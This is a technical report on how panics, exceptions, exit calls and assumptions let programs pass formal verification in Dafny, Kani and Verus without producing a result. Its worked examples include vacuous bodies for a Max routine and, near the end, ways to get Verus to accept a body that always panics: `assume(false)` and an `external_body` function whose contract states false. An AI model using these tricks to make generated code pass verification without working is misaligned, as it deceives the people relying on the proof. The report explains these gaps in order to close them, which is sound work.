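# Panics, exceptions and exit calls as a way to satisfy verified postconditions without producing a result

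## What a verified postcondition promises

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a written specification on every input the specification allows. The core of a single routine's specification is usually a postcondition, which is a condition on the result and the final state that must hold when a call to the routine returns. On its own, a postcondition requires nothing of a call that never returns. A routine that crashes, throws an exception or shuts down the whole process can therefore satisfy its postcondition without computing anything, provided that the verifier (the program that checks the proof) accepts such endings. In a normal return, the routine hands control and any result back to its caller. This report calls any other ending an abort.

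The gap has existed since the field began, but it matters more in practice now that language models write programs that a verifier may accept or reject without any human reading them.

### Contracts and Hoare triples

A routine's contract consists of a precondition, which the caller must establish before the call, and a postcondition, which the routine must then establish. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, marks preconditions with the keyword `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`. According to the dafny-lang community's *Dafny Reference Manual*, the verifier checks the precondition at every call to the routine and assumes it while checking the routine's body.

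The notation behind such contracts dates from 1969, when Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* combined a precondition, a program and a description of its result in a single formula. The formula, now written `{P} S {Q}` and called a Hoare triple, means that if P is true before the program S starts, then Q will be true "on its completion". Most of the trouble with aborts arises because the triple promises Q only if S completes.

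Three years before Hoare's paper, as Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, recount, Peter Naur had already verified a small Algol 60 program that finds the greatest number in an array. The same task makes a convenient example. In Dafny its contract looks like this:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
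  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
```

The array must not be empty, since an empty array has no largest element. The result must occur somewhere in the array, and no element may exceed it. Both `ensures` clauses are necessary. Without the first, a body could return a huge number that is not in the array, and without the second, it could always return `a[0]`.

### From code to proof obligations

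An automatic verifier turns the contract and the code into a logical formula and passes it to a solver. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for Dafny. The tool works backwards from the postcondition Q to the weakest precondition of the body S, written wp(S, Q), which is the condition on the starting state that is necessary and sufficient for S to terminate with Q true. It then forms the verification condition P ⇒ wp(S, Q), where P is the routine's precondition, and uses a solver, typically Z3, to check whether any values make it false. If none do, the routine is verified.

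Their illustration is a smaller Max that takes two integers a and b. Its body sets m to a if a ≥ b and to b otherwise, and its postcondition requires m to be at least as large as both and equal to one of them. Working backwards means substituting the assigned value for m in each branch:

- if a ≥ b, then a ≥ a, a ≥ b, and (a = a or a = b);
- if a < b, then b ≥ a, b ≥ b, and (b = a or b = b).

Both lines are true for all integers, so the solver finds no counterexample.

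Loops need help, because the verifier cannot know in advance how many times one will run. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first round and after every later one. Here is a correct body for the array version, which will be body (a):

```dafny
{
  m := a[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= n <= a.Length
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < n && a[i] == m
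    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= m
  {
    if a[n] > m { m := a[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The invariants mean that m is the largest of the first n elements. The solver has to prove that this is true at the start, when n is 1, and that each iteration preserves it. When the loop ends, n equals the length of the array, so the invariants become the two `ensures` clauses.

### Three bodies that abort

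Each of the next three bodies can stop a call before it returns, using Dafny's `expect` statement. The verifier assumes the statement's condition is true, while the compiled program tests it and halts if it is false.

```dafny
// (b) always aborts
{
  expect false;
}

// (c) aborts only on arrays of more than 1,000 elements
{
  expect a.Length <= 1000;
  // ... then the loop of body (a)
}

// (d) a loop, followed by a runtime check of the answer
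{
  m := a[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= n <= a.Length
  {
    if a[n] > m { m := a[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
  expect exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m;
  expect forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m;
}
```

Dafny's rules allow all of them. In (b) the verifier assumes something false, from which any postcondition follows. In (d) it assumes what it was supposed to prove, so the programmer can drop the invariants about m. The programmer could even delete the loop and leave only `m := a[0]`. The proof would still succeed, but the compiled program would return only when the first element was the largest.

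Bodies like these occur in ordinary code. *On a New Notion of Partial Refinement* (Sekerinski and Zhang, 2013) gives three reasons why real code falls short of an idealized specification: inherent limits of the implementation, features that nobody has written yet, and faults. Body (b) is an example of the second, for which the paper cites Microsoft's .NET documentation. The documentation recommends that an unfinished method throw a `NotImplementedException`. Body (c) resembles the first. The paper gives the example of a collection that may hold any number of machine integers and must report their sum. No real implementation can always meet this specification, because memory can run out and the sum can overflow.

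### How a call can end

Programming languages offer more ways out of a call than the two that people usually have in mind, success and failure:

- A normal return gives the caller control and, for Max, a number.
- A returned error value is also a normal return. The routine reports failure through its result, so the postcondition applies to that result like any other. A Max that returned −1 to signal trouble would break its contract on the array [3, 5], and a verifier would notice.
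- An exception leaves the routine by a second exit. Some enclosing piece of code may catch it and carry on, but the original call has produced no result.
- A panic is a language's built-in reaction to an unrecoverable error. In Rust it either kills the process or unwinds the stack, which means that it leaves the active calls one by one, running their clean-up code, until something catches it or the thread ends.
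- An exit call ends the whole process and passes a status number to the operating system. The caller inside the program gets nothing at all.
- Endless running is not an ending, strictly speaking, but for a caller waiting on the result it comes to the same thing.

Only the first two of the six produce a result that the `ensures` clauses of Max can describe. Some languages also let a programmer attach conditions to exceptions. Others, such as Eiffel as Sekerinski and Zhang describe it, give a method a normal and an exceptional exit but a single postcondition. A call takes the normal exit if it has established the postcondition and the exceptional exit if it cannot, which is how body (d) behaves.

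A call can also end for reasons outside the program text. Hoare's list includes numbers that grow out of range, exhausted storage and an operating system's time limit. Even body (a), which has a complete proof, returns nothing if the operating system kills the process halfway through a long array.

### Partial and total correctness

Under partial correctness, a triple `{P} S {Q}` holds if S, started in a state where P is true, can finish only in a state where Q is true. Total correctness also requires that S finish. Hoare's original rules prove only partial correctness, and he wrote that a triple describes the results "provided that the program successfully terminates".

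His own worked example depends on that proviso. The program divides x by y through repeated subtraction over the nonnegative integers, and he proves, without any precondition, that the remainder is smaller than y. When y is 0, no nonnegative integer can satisfy this, but the theorem is still true because, as Apt and Olderog note, the program does not terminate in that case.

The standard remedy is a proof of termination. In 1949 Alan Turing proposed that the programmer name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops. The modern version is a termination function, an integer that decreases on every iteration of the loop but never falls below zero. For body (a), `a.Length - n` works. Dafny requires such an argument for loops and recursion unless the programmer writes `decreases *`.

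This rules out endless running but not aborts. Body (b) has no loop or recursion, so its termination proof is trivial, and the program does stop. But "terminates" has two senses. Hoare used the narrow sense in "successfully terminates", counting a program cut short by an overflow or a storage limit as having failed to terminate. In the broader sense, a program terminates if it does not run forever, and a decreasing quantity can show only that. Manna and Pnueli (1975), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, called a program totally correct if it terminates and is logically correct, which matches Hoare's definition only if "terminates" has the narrow sense.

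In the simplest textbook languages the two senses coincide, because no statement can stop a program midway. They began to differ in the 1970s with Edsger Dijkstra's guarded commands, in which an `if` statement lists several conditions, each with its own action, and fails when none of them is true. Apt and Olderog give a version that finds the larger of two numbers: if x ≥ y, set max to x; if y ≥ x, set max to y. At least one condition always holds. If the conditions are changed to x > y and y > x, the program fails when the two numbers are equal. It still satisfies partial correctness, because any maximum it delivers is correct, and termination, because it has no loop, but it produces no result for equal inputs.

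For this reason, the proof rule for total correctness that Apt and Olderog reproduce also requires the precondition to imply that at least one of the conditions is true. Their earlier *Introduction to Program Verification* lists absence of failures as a property separate from partial correctness and termination. Total correctness in the sense that matters to a caller, that the program returns and the postcondition holds, requires all three.

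| Body of Max | Returns on | Partially correct | Stops eventually | Totally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) correct loop | every non-empty array | yes | yes | yes |
| (b) always aborts | no array | yes | yes | no |
| (c) aborts above 1,000 elements | arrays of 1 to 1,000 elements | yes | yes | no |
| (d) loop, then check | every array on which the loop is right | yes | yes | only if the loop is always right |

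With the loop printed above, (d) never halts early and is as good as (a). But the verifier has not proved this, and it would have returned the same result for a broken loop.

### The loophole

The partial-correctness claim about Max is that, for every non-empty array a, if Max(a) returns a number m, then m occurs in a and no element of a exceeds m. Body (b) never returns a number, so the "if" condition is false for every array. An implication with a false condition is true, so the claim is true of body (b).

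To restate this with sets, let M(σ) be the set of final states in which S can finish when it starts in σ. Partial correctness requires that, for every σ satisfying P, every state in M(σ) satisfies Q. If we treat a halted run as having no final state, then M(σ) is empty for body (b), so it contains no state that could violate Q.

A verification is a vacuous pass if it succeeds even though some or all allowed inputs yield no result. Body (b) is the extreme case and the easiest to notice, since a single test run exposes it. Body (c) is vacuous only on long arrays, so it would pass a test suite that contained only short ones, and the verifier's report would be the same as for body (a).

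A stronger postcondition does not help. Body (b) would meet even `ensures false`, which no returned value could satisfy. An `ensures` clause applies only once Max(a) has returned, so it cannot supply the missing, separate claim that Max(a) returns for every non-empty array.

*Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Rust verification tool of the same name checks a contract. The tool constructs arbitrary inputs, assumes the precondition, executes the function symbolically, asserts the postcondition, and verifies that the function changed only the memory it was allowed to change. Because the assertion comes after the call, a path where the function panics never reaches it, and the assertion cannot fail there. Kani still catches such paths because it treats the panic itself as a violation, so a Rust version of body (b) that panicked would fail its check. Delmas and colleagues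 call this "partial correctness with panic safety". The tool's designers added panic safety, which the Hoare triple does not require.

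## Three ways a verifier can treat an abort

Kani's designers chose to count every panic as a violation, which is one of three options for an abort:

- A verifier can forbid aborts. An abort is then an error, and the proof must show that no allowed input leads to one.
- It can specify them. An abort is then a second legitimate way for the call to end, and a separate condition must hold when it happens.
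- It can ignore them. A path that aborts ends there, and the programmer has nothing more to prove about it.

All three are settings of a single formula, so it is possible to calculate what each of them lets through.

### Two exits, two conditions

Classical Hoare logic does not allow for these options. Huisman and Jacobs (2000) point out in *Java Program Verification via a Hoare Logic with Abrupt Termination* that it assumes a statement either terminates normally or never terminates. They model a Java statement as a function with three possible outcomes: it hangs, it ends normally in a new state, or it ends abruptly in a state tagged with a reason. They regard abrupt termination as fundamentally different from hanging because surrounding code may catch an exception and continue, whereas nothing can recover from an endless loop. They also count a `return` in the middle of a loop as abrupt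 termination, since it ends the loop early even though the method returns normally to its caller.

Flaviu Cristian worked on the same problem in 1984. He gave each exit its own weakest-precondition function, one for normal endings and one for each kind of exception, as Sekerinski recounts in *Exceptions for Dependability* (2011). Separate functions cannot express a program that may freely choose between its exits, and they can also contradict each other. Sekerinski's example is a statement whose normal function is always true, which implies that it achieves everything, and whose exceptional function is always false, which implies that it guarantees nothing.

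In *Semantics of Exceptions* (1993), Rustan Leino and Jan van de Snepscheut used a single function of two postconditions instead, which they derived from a description of a program's possible execution traces. Sekerinski takes the same function as his starting point:

wp(S, Q, R) is the weakest condition on the starting state under which S terminates, with Q true if it ends normally and R true if it ends exceptionally.

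A routine with precondition P and body S is correct when P ⇒ wp(S, Q, R), where Q must hold if S returns normally and R must hold if it aborts in any way. Forbidding aborts means setting R to false, which no state satisfies, so no run may abort. Ignoring aborts means setting R to true, which every state satisfies. Specifying aborts means setting R to a condition that only some states satisfy.

### The rules

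These five rules are enough for most of what follows:

```
wp(skip, Q, R)      =  Q
wp(raise, Q, R)     =  R
wp(assert B, Q, R)  =  B ∧ Q
wp(assume B, Q, R)  =  B ⇒ Q
wp(S ; T, Q, R)     =  wp(S, wp(T, Q, R), R)
```

The statement `skip` does nothing and ends normally, so Q must already be true. The statement `raise` aborts at once, so R must be true, whether or not Q is.

Before proving anything about a program, verifiers translate it into a simplified language that includes `assert` and `assume`. Leino, Millstein and Saxe (2005), in *Generating Error Traces from Verification-Condition Counterexamples*, explain that the programmer is responsible for making sure that B holds at `assert B`, but is "off the hook" if B does not hold at `assume B`. To verify a postcondition Q, the verifier must therefore prove both B and Q for `assert B`, but for `assume B` it must prove Q only where B is true.

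In the sequence S ; T, T runs after S ends normally, so S must establish T's precondition. An abort in S skips T, so R remains the postcondition for that abort. Exception handlers reverse the roles, with wp(try S catch T, Q, R) = wp(S, Q, wp(T, Q, R)), because T runs only if S aborts.

A runtime test is different from both `assert` and `assume`. It evaluates a condition while the program runs and aborts if the condition is false. Sekerinski defines it as a conditional containing a `raise`. With the name `check B`, and supposing that B can always be evaluated, its rule is:

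```
wp(check B, Q, R)  =  (B ⇒ Q) ∧ (¬B ⇒ R)
```

If R is false, the second half becomes ¬B ⇒ false, which is equivalent to B, so the whole formula reduces to B ∧ Q, the rule for `assert`. If R is true, the second half disappears and leaves B ⇒ Q, the rule for `assume`. A verifier that forbids aborts must therefore prove B, while one that ignores them can assume B without proof, even though the compiled instruction is the same. Dafny's `expect` is an assumption of this kind, according to the *Statements* chapter of the Dafny manual.

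For a loop, the programmer supplies an invariant and a decreasing quantity. Sekerinski's rule requires each iteration either to preserve the invariant and decrease the quantity, or to abort with R true. When R is true by definition, an iteration that immediately aborts satisfies the rule for any invariant and any quantity, so requiring a proof of termination does not rule out a loop that aborts.

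Sekerinski also proves that weakening either postcondition weakens the precondition. So a program that passes when R is false passes for every R, and a program that passes for some R also passes when R is true.

A verifier can use different settings for different kinds of abort. In Why3, as *The Why and How of Deductive Program Verification* (Filliâtre, 2026) describes it, the proof must rule out division by zero, out-of-range array accesses and failed assertions, but each declared exception has its own postcondition. Filliâtre's example is a binary search that returns a position where the value occurs and raises `Not_found` only if the value occurs nowhere in the array. If the value is present, the exception's postcondition is false, so a search that ends must return. If the value is absent, no position satisfies the normal postcondition, so a search that ends must raise the exception. Dafny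 also mixes settings. It requires a proof that every array index is in range but accepts `expect` without one.

### The four bodies of Max

To compare the settings on Max, let N be the length of the array and Q the conjunction of the two `ensures` clauses. The precondition is N > 0. Each `expect` in the four bodies becomes a `check`, so that the verifier's treatment of it depends only on R. For the example of a specified abort, let R be N > 1000, as though the contract allowed Max to abort on arrays of more than 1,000 elements.

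Body (a), the correct loop, begins by reading `a[0]`, which aborts if the array is empty. Its weakest precondition is therefore N > 0 ∨ R. The contract allows only non-empty arrays, so this is true whatever R is.

Body (b) is `check false`, which gives (false ⇒ Q) ∧ (true ⇒ R), or simply R.

Body (c) runs `check N <= 1000` and then the correct loop. On non-empty arrays the loop's weakest precondition is true, so the weakest precondition of the whole body is (N ≤ 1000 ⇒ true) ∧ (N > 1000 ⇒ R), which simplifies to N ≤ 1000 ∨ R.

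Body (d) consists of a loop, L, followed by two checks that together test Q. The condition required just before the checks is (Q ⇒ Q) ∧ (¬Q ⇒ R), which simplifies to Q ∨ R. The weakest precondition of the whole body is therefore wp(L, Q ∨ R, R). If R is false, this becomes wp(L, Q, false), so the loop must find the right answer by itself. If R is true, it becomes wp(L, true, true), so the loop only has to terminate.

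| Body | Condition on non-empty arrays | Aborts forbidden (R = false) | Aborts specified (R = N > 1000) | Aborts ignored (R = true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) correct loop | true | passes | passes | passes |
| (b) always aborts | R | fails for every array | fails for arrays of up to 1,000 elements | passes |
| (c) aborts above 1,000 elements | N ≤ 1000 ∨ R | fails for longer arrays | passes | passes |
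| (d) loop, then check | wp(L, Q ∨ R, R) | needs invariants about m | needs invariants about m | passes |

When the verifier ignores aborts, all four bodies get the same verdict. When it forbids them, only (a) passes as printed. Body (d) fails only because its loop lacks the two invariants about m. Copying them from (a) makes (d) pass, but no invariants could do that if the loop had a bug.

Body (a) passes in the middle setting even though it never aborts, because R permits an abort on long arrays but doesn't require one. To require one, the contract would have to rule out a normal return on those arrays, for instance by adding `ensures a.Length <= 1000`.

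Sekerinski and Zhang use the precondition as R, so a failing statement must leave the precondition true. Even then, they write, `raise` "miraculously satisfies any partial correctness specification", because it changes nothing. None of the four bodies of Max modifies the array, so they would all pass here too. The restriction matters for routines that update something, such as a bank transfer whose precondition is that two balances add up to a certain total. A transfer that aborts after the withdrawal but before the deposit would pass if R were `true` but fail if R were the precondition.

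"Partial correctness" has several definitions, so readers cannot tell from the term alone how a verifier treats an abort. Huisman and Jacobs allow a partially correct program to hang or abort. Under Filliâtre's definition for programs with runtime errors, it may run forever but may not crash. Sekerinski and Zhang require it to terminate but allow it to abort.

### The law of the excluded miracle

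Edsger Dijkstra's original calculus has only one postcondition, and one of its laws is

```
wp(S, false)  =  false
```

No state satisfies the postcondition `false`, so no starting state can guarantee that a program will end in a state that does. Dijkstra called this the law of the excluded miracle. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) calls a program feasible if it obeys this law and miraculous otherwise.

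The statement `assume false` is miraculous. Its weakest precondition for a postcondition Q is false ⇒ Q, which is true for every Q, including false. It therefore meets every specification. Morgan and colleagues prove that no program free of miracles can implement it, but they keep miracles in their mathematics because they simplify intermediate steps, as negative numbers do in arithmetic. A programmer who takes a wrong step while deriving a program may arrive at a miracle. Since a miracle can be refined only into other miracles, the derivation then never reaches executable code.

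If a verifier treats a halt as `assume false`, then wp(halt, false) = true and the law fails. Yet body (b) is executable, since a compiler will translate it and the program will run until it halts.

The two-condition calculus resolves the conflict. For a program with two exits, the law becomes wp(S, false, false) = false, because no execution can reach either exit in a state that satisfies false. `raise` obeys this law, since wp(raise, false, false) = false. The equation wp(raise, false, true) = true means only that `raise` never exits normally. `raise` looks miraculous only because R is fixed at true and then left out of the notation. By contrast, `assume false` still breaks the law with two exits, because its weakest precondition is true for any two postconditions.

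In Dijkstra's tradition, a crash is the worst thing a program can do. In Sekerinski's chapter, the statement `abort` guarantees nothing, and its weakest precondition is false for every postcondition. Another statement, `stop`, blocks all further execution and has the weakest precondition true. A verifier that ignores aborts treats a crash as `stop` instead of `abort`.

Morgan and colleagues sketch a way to execute some miracles by backtracking. Their program searches an array for a value v by choosing an index i at random and then requiring that a[i] = v. If the requirement fails, the program goes back and chooses again, and it must find a suitable index if there is one. A similar Max would choose any element and require that it be the largest, which would be slow but correct. The version of body (d) that has only `m := a[0]` before its checks has the same requirement, but it halts if a[0]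 is not the largest element. A verifier that ignores aborts uses the formula B ⇒ Q for the requirement in both cases, although only the backtracking program always finds the answer.

### Whether ignoring aborts is unsound

A proof system is unsound if it can prove something false. Whether a verifier that accepts `ensures false` is unsound depends on what its proofs are meant to establish.

Consider what a caller does with a contract. In Filliâtre's rule for a call to a routine f, leaving out side effects, the caller must prove f's precondition and may then assume its postcondition:

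```
wp(f(t), Q)  =  P_f  ∧  (for every result, Q_f ⇒ Q)
```

Here P_f and Q_f are f's precondition and postcondition, with the actual arguments substituted for the parameters. The caller's proof does not use the body of f.

Q_f is true whenever control reaches the line after the call to f. If f aborts, the code after the call does not run, so the program never relies on Q_f. If f returns, every runtime check along the way succeeded, so the facts the verifier assumed at those checks were true, and so is the postcondition it derived from them.

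The verifier has therefore proved that, for every non-empty array, Max either aborts or returns the largest element. It is a mistake to read this as a proof that Max always returns the largest element of a non-empty array.

This defence has two conditions, one of which is that the test must actually run and stop the program if it fails. Suppose the body of Max were `m := 0` followed by a plain `assume` of the postcondition, and a compiler dropped the `assume`. Max would return 0 for the array [3, 5], and its caller would rely on a false postcondition. Delmas and colleagues warn Kani's users that an `assume(false)` makes a proof vacuously true, and advise them to review assumptions as carefully as code.

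The other condition is that nothing may catch the abort and continue as though the postcondition held. In a language with exceptions, a caller might write `try m := Max(a) catch m := 0`. A verifier that considered only the normal path would conclude that m is then the largest element of a, but with body (b), m is 0. The handler rule correctly accounts for the abort leading to the handler, so the weakest precondition becomes "0 is the largest element of a". Setting R to true is safe only where no handler remains to run.

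### How one aborting callee spreads

A routine that aborts can make everything after a call to it provable, even if the word `false` appears nowhere in the program. This version of Max has lost its precondition and checks for an empty array at run time instead:

```dafny
method MaxAny(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
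{
  expect a.Length > 0;
  // ... then the loop of body (a)
}

method Caller() returns (x: int)
  ensures x == 0 && x == 1
{
  var empty := new int[0];
  var m := MaxAny(empty);
  x := 7;
}
```

`MaxAny` is reasonable defensive programming, and it meets its contract whenever it returns. But its first `ensures` clause states that m occurs in the array, which is impossible if the array is empty. After the call, the verifier therefore assumes something false, from which it can prove anything. It accepts that x is both 0 and 1, although the next line sets x to 7. It would also accept an out-of-range array access there, because it could prove the index valid from the same false assumption.

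This is consistent with what the program does, since it halts inside `MaxAny` and never reaches `x := 7`. But the proof gives no assurance about code after the call. If such a call came at the start of a main program, the verifier would approve all the code after it, whether or not it was correct.

Body (b) with the original contract affects callers' proofs less. A caller that passes [3, 5] can conclude that m is 5 but not that m is 0, because every non-empty array has a largest element, so the postcondition is never contradictory. A caller can prove anything after a call only when no result could satisfy the postcondition for the given arguments.

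An endless loop has the same effect under partial correctness, and the remedy there is a separate proof of termination. A theorem of Sekerinski's makes it possible to deal with aborts in the same way. He shows that reasoning about the two exits can be split, and with R set to false his theorem becomes:

```
wp(S, Q, false)  =  wp(S, Q, true)  ∧  wp(S, true, false)
```

Readers usually take a verified postcondition to mean the left side. On the right, the first part is what a verifier proves when it ignores aborts, and the second is the condition under which S always returns, with any result at all. For body (c), the first part is true and the second is N ≤ 1000, which agrees with the table. The second part does not mention Q, so a different tool can check it without a specification of what Max should compute.

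The difficulty of that check depends on the body. For (c), a solver only has to compare the precondition with the limit of 1,000 to find that longer arrays abort. For (d), it has to show that the final checks never fail by proving that the loop always finds the largest element, which is the whole original problem.

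## Panics in Rust and which tools prove their absence

Several tools can prove that a Rust routine never panics on any input its precondition allows, even if no one has specified what the routine should compute. This property is called panic freedom. Most of these tools attempt the proof by default, so a Rust version of body (b) that panics outright will usually fail verification. But most also have settings, annotations or gaps that can let it through.

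### Where panics come from

The *Panic* chapter of the Rust reference describes a panic as a response to an error from which programmers do not normally expect the surrounding code to recover. A programmer can trigger one with the macro `panic!`. The macros `unreachable!`, for code that should never run, and `unimplemented!`, for code that nobody has written yet, also panic. So does `assert!` when its condition is false. According to Rust's documentation, this check runs in both debug and release builds, and programmers cannot disable it.

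Many panics come from ordinary operations. Reading outside the bounds of an array causes one, as does dividing an integer by zero. The method `unwrap` extracts the value from an `Option`, which may be empty, or from a `Result`, which may hold an error instead. It panics if there is no value to extract, according to Rust's library documentation. Here is body (a) of Max in Rust:

```rust
fn max(a: &[i32]) -> i32 {
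    let mut m = a[0];
    let mut n = 1;
    while n < a.len() {
        if a[n] > m { m = a[n]; }
        n += 1;
    }
    m
}
```

Reading `a[0]` panics if the array is empty, which the precondition rules out. Reading `a[n]` would panic if n reached the array's length, and `n += 1` could panic if n were the largest number its type can hold. The loop condition prevents both by keeping n below the length.

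A Rust programmer would more likely write the whole body as `*a.iter().max().unwrap()`. The `unwrap` panics if `max` returns `None`, so to rule out a panic, a verifier needs a guarantee that the library's `max` finds a value in every non-empty array.

Integer overflow in Rust panics in debug builds and wraps around in release builds unless the programmer configures it otherwise, as Ferrous Systems' *Building Robust Programs with Kani* explains. Take a function that returns x + 1 for an 8-bit unsigned x, with the postcondition that the result exceeds x. For x = 255, the debug build panics and the release build returns 0. A verifier that ignored overflow panics would accept the postcondition, which is sound only for the debug build because the release build lacks the runtime check. A proof that x + 1 never overflows would establish the postcondition for both builds.

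### Unwinding the stack or killing the process

A compiler flag determines whether a panic in Rust unwinds the stack or kills the process. Most platforms unwind by default. A programmer can stop the unwinding with `catch_unwind`, and a thread started with `thread::spawn` stops it at the thread's boundary, so other threads can carry on. If the panic kills the process, the program cannot recover.

Programs built without the standard library must supply their own panic handler. The example handler in Rust's reference logs a message and then enters an infinite loop, so a program that uses it never terminates after a panic.

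A verifier can safely ignore aborts only if no handler can run afterwards, but when a panic unwinds, a handler may still run. The program may then continue after a call to Max that produced no result, and it may use data that the interrupted code left half-updated. If a Rust function unwinds into C code that called it and was compiled without support for unwinding, the behaviour is undefined, so the panic may not stop the program cleanly.

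### Kani: every panic is a failed assertion

Kani combines partial correctness with panic safety. It translates every panic into an assertion violation, including, according to Delmas and colleagues, failed `assert!` calls, `unwrap` on an empty value, overflow and out-of-bounds access. This translation amounts to setting R to false in the two-exit formula, except that Kani leaves termination partly to the user.

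To check for panics, a user has to write only a proof harness. This resembles a unit test, except that it calls the code on arbitrary inputs instead of chosen ones:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(9)]
fn check_max() {
    let a: [i32; 8] = kani::any();
    max(&a);
}
```

Kani converts the code into a logical formula that covers all 2^256 arrays of eight 32-bit integers. The number 9 limits how many times Kani copies out the loop body, and Kani reports a failure if the loop might need more. Body (b) would fail this harness, but body (c) would pass because the harness never builds an array of more than 1,000 elements. Delmas and colleagues list the assumptions behind a successful run, and one of them is that the harness covers the possible inputs.

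A recursive function can also pass verification without producing a result. To verify such a function against its contract, Kani assumes that the contract holds for the recursive calls and then checks the body. It does not verify that the recursion ends. A Max that only calls itself on the same array therefore meets its contract, because the inner call is assumed to return the largest element. At run time, it never returns, and the repeated calls normally exhaust the stack. The user can supply a decreasing quantity for a loop, and Kani issues a warning if it is missing.

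The best record of what panic checks find in practice comes from Hifitime, a Rust library for high-precision time used in the Blue Ghost Mission 1 moon landing. In 2022 and 2023 its author, who had little formal verification experience, wrote 11 harnesses that checked only for panic freedom and contained no postconditions. In a single pull request, they exposed eight categories of bugs that the library's 78 existing tests had missed. Several were overflows near the smallest and largest durations the library can represent.

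By 2024, Hifitime had 168 Kani harnesses. Tools could generate most of them automatically because a panic check needs no specification, but 57 of the 158 generated harnesses exceeded a 60-second limit. Almost every arithmetic operation in Hifitime calls `normalize`, and Kani reanalyzed the loop in `normalize` for every caller.

Delmas and colleagues then used an AI coding assistant to help add contracts, with postconditions for 84 functions and preconditions for 41. Once Kani had verified the contract of `normalize`, it could use the contract in place of the loop when checking callers. The resulting 153 harnesses check what functions compute as well as whether they panic, and the work uncovered six more bugs. In one, a conversion to nanoseconds subtracted where it should have added for negative durations longer than a century. It returned a wrong number without panicking, and an existing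 test expected that number.

Delmas and colleagues write that the original harnesses could not have expressed any of the six bugs. This is convincing for bugs like the wrong sign, but two of the six were arithmetic panics. One came from taking the absolute value of the smallest 64-bit integer, which has no positive 64-bit counterpart, and the other from an addition at the largest possible year. A panic check on those functions with unrestricted inputs should have been enough to find both.

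Kani also found a panic in Firecracker, the virtual machine monitor behind AWS Lambda, that Firecracker's tests and fuzzing (running a program on large numbers of generated inputs) had missed. Firecracker shares memory with the guest system it runs, and the guest may be hostile. By treating the guest's memory as arbitrary, Kani found that a guest could make Firecracker panic during boot by placing part of a device queue at an address in a range reserved for devices.

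In Cedar, a language for authorization policies, a text-search function panicked if the search term was a character that takes up several bytes. The function could cut a string in the middle of such a character, which Rust does not allow. Cedar's developers were already comparing its behaviour with a formal reference model, but this had not revealed the bug.

In a third case, a fuzzer ran a test for Amazon's network library s2n-quic more than 16 million times over ten minutes without finding a failure. Kani found a failing assertion in the same test within 20 seconds. The failure occurred only near the size at which a length field grows from one byte to two. A panic confined to so few inputs resembles body (c), and random testing is unlikely to find it.

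### Verus: functions that may unwind

Verus adds contracts and proofs to Rust, checks them with an SMT solver, and removes them before compilation. Its `assert` states a condition for the solver to prove and, unlike Rust's `assert!`, has no effect at run time.

A Verus contract can also specify whether a function may unwind. By default it may, according to Verus' *Unwinding signature*. A programmer can write `no_unwind` to promise that the function never unwinds, or `no_unwind when C` to promise this for inputs that satisfy condition C. Verus rules out common causes of unwinding, such as integer overflow, regardless of the signature.

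The manual's example is a function `get` that takes an index i and should return the element at that position, or unwind if i is out of range. Its contract has two parts:

- The signature `no_unwind when i < self.len()` forbids unwinding for every valid index.
- The postcondition requires both that i is less than the length and that the result is the element at position i.

Suppose the index is 2 and the length is 5. The function is not allowed to unwind, so if it finishes, it must return normally, and the postcondition guarantees the right element. If the index is 7 instead, a normal return would make the postcondition false, because 7 is not less than 5, so the function is allowed to finish only by unwinding.

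In the two-exit formula, Q is the postcondition and R is i ≥ length. The contract therefore both permits and requires an abort for invalid indices. For body (c) of Max, the corresponding signature would be `no_unwind when a.len() <= 1000`. Omitting the signature sets R to true for unwinding.

Verus limits where a function may unwind because a panic in Rust does not necessarily end the program. Verified code often maintains an invariant over shared data, such as two bank balances adding up to a fixed total, and may break it temporarily inside a marked block. Verus forbids unwinding inside such a block, since another thread, or code that catches the panic, could then see the money missing from both accounts. User-written clean-up code must also be declared `no_unwind`.

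### Does body (b) verify in Verus?

The obvious way to write body (b) in Verus is with `unreached`, a library function for code that should never run:

```rust
fn max(a: &Vec<i32>) -> (m: i32)
    requires a@.len() > 0,
    ensures
        exists|i: int| 0 <= i < a@.len() && a@[i] == m,
        forall|i: int| 0 <= i < a@.len() ==> a@[i] <= m,
{
    unreached()
}
```

Verus rejects this because `unreached` has the precondition `false` in the source code of Verus' standard library, *vstd* (2025). To allow the call, Verus would have to prove `false` from the fact that the array is not empty, and it cannot.

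The library's macro for an explicit panic, `vpanic!`, has the precondition `allow_panic()`. This is false unless the feature of the same name is enabled, so body (b) fails here too. According to a comment in the source, the default is meant to enforce panic-free code. With the feature enabled, body (b) should pass, because the function behind `vpanic!` never returns and Max's postcondition only has to hold on return.

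Rust's ordinary `panic!` is harder to assess. According to another comment, it may call a routine with a private argument type that Verus cannot support. Verus would therefore probably reject it as an unsupported feature rather than report a failed proof.

Even with panics disallowed, a programmer can get Verus to accept body (b) in at least two ways. One is to write `assume(false)` before the call to `unreached`, which lets Verus prove anything, including that call's precondition, `false`. Verus deletes the `assume` before compilation, and the remaining program panics on every array.

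The other way is to put the panic in a function that Verus does not examine. The attribute `external_body` instructs Verus to accept a function's contract without checking its body, as Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* explains. A programmer could use it like this:

```rust
#[verifier::external_body]
fn give_up() -> (m: i32)
    ensures false,
{
    panic!()
}
```

An implementation of Max that returns `give_up()` meets its contract because Verus assumes false after the call. `give_up` never returns, so it never violates its own postcondition. Its contract is therefore true, and a reviewer looking for false assumptions would not find one.

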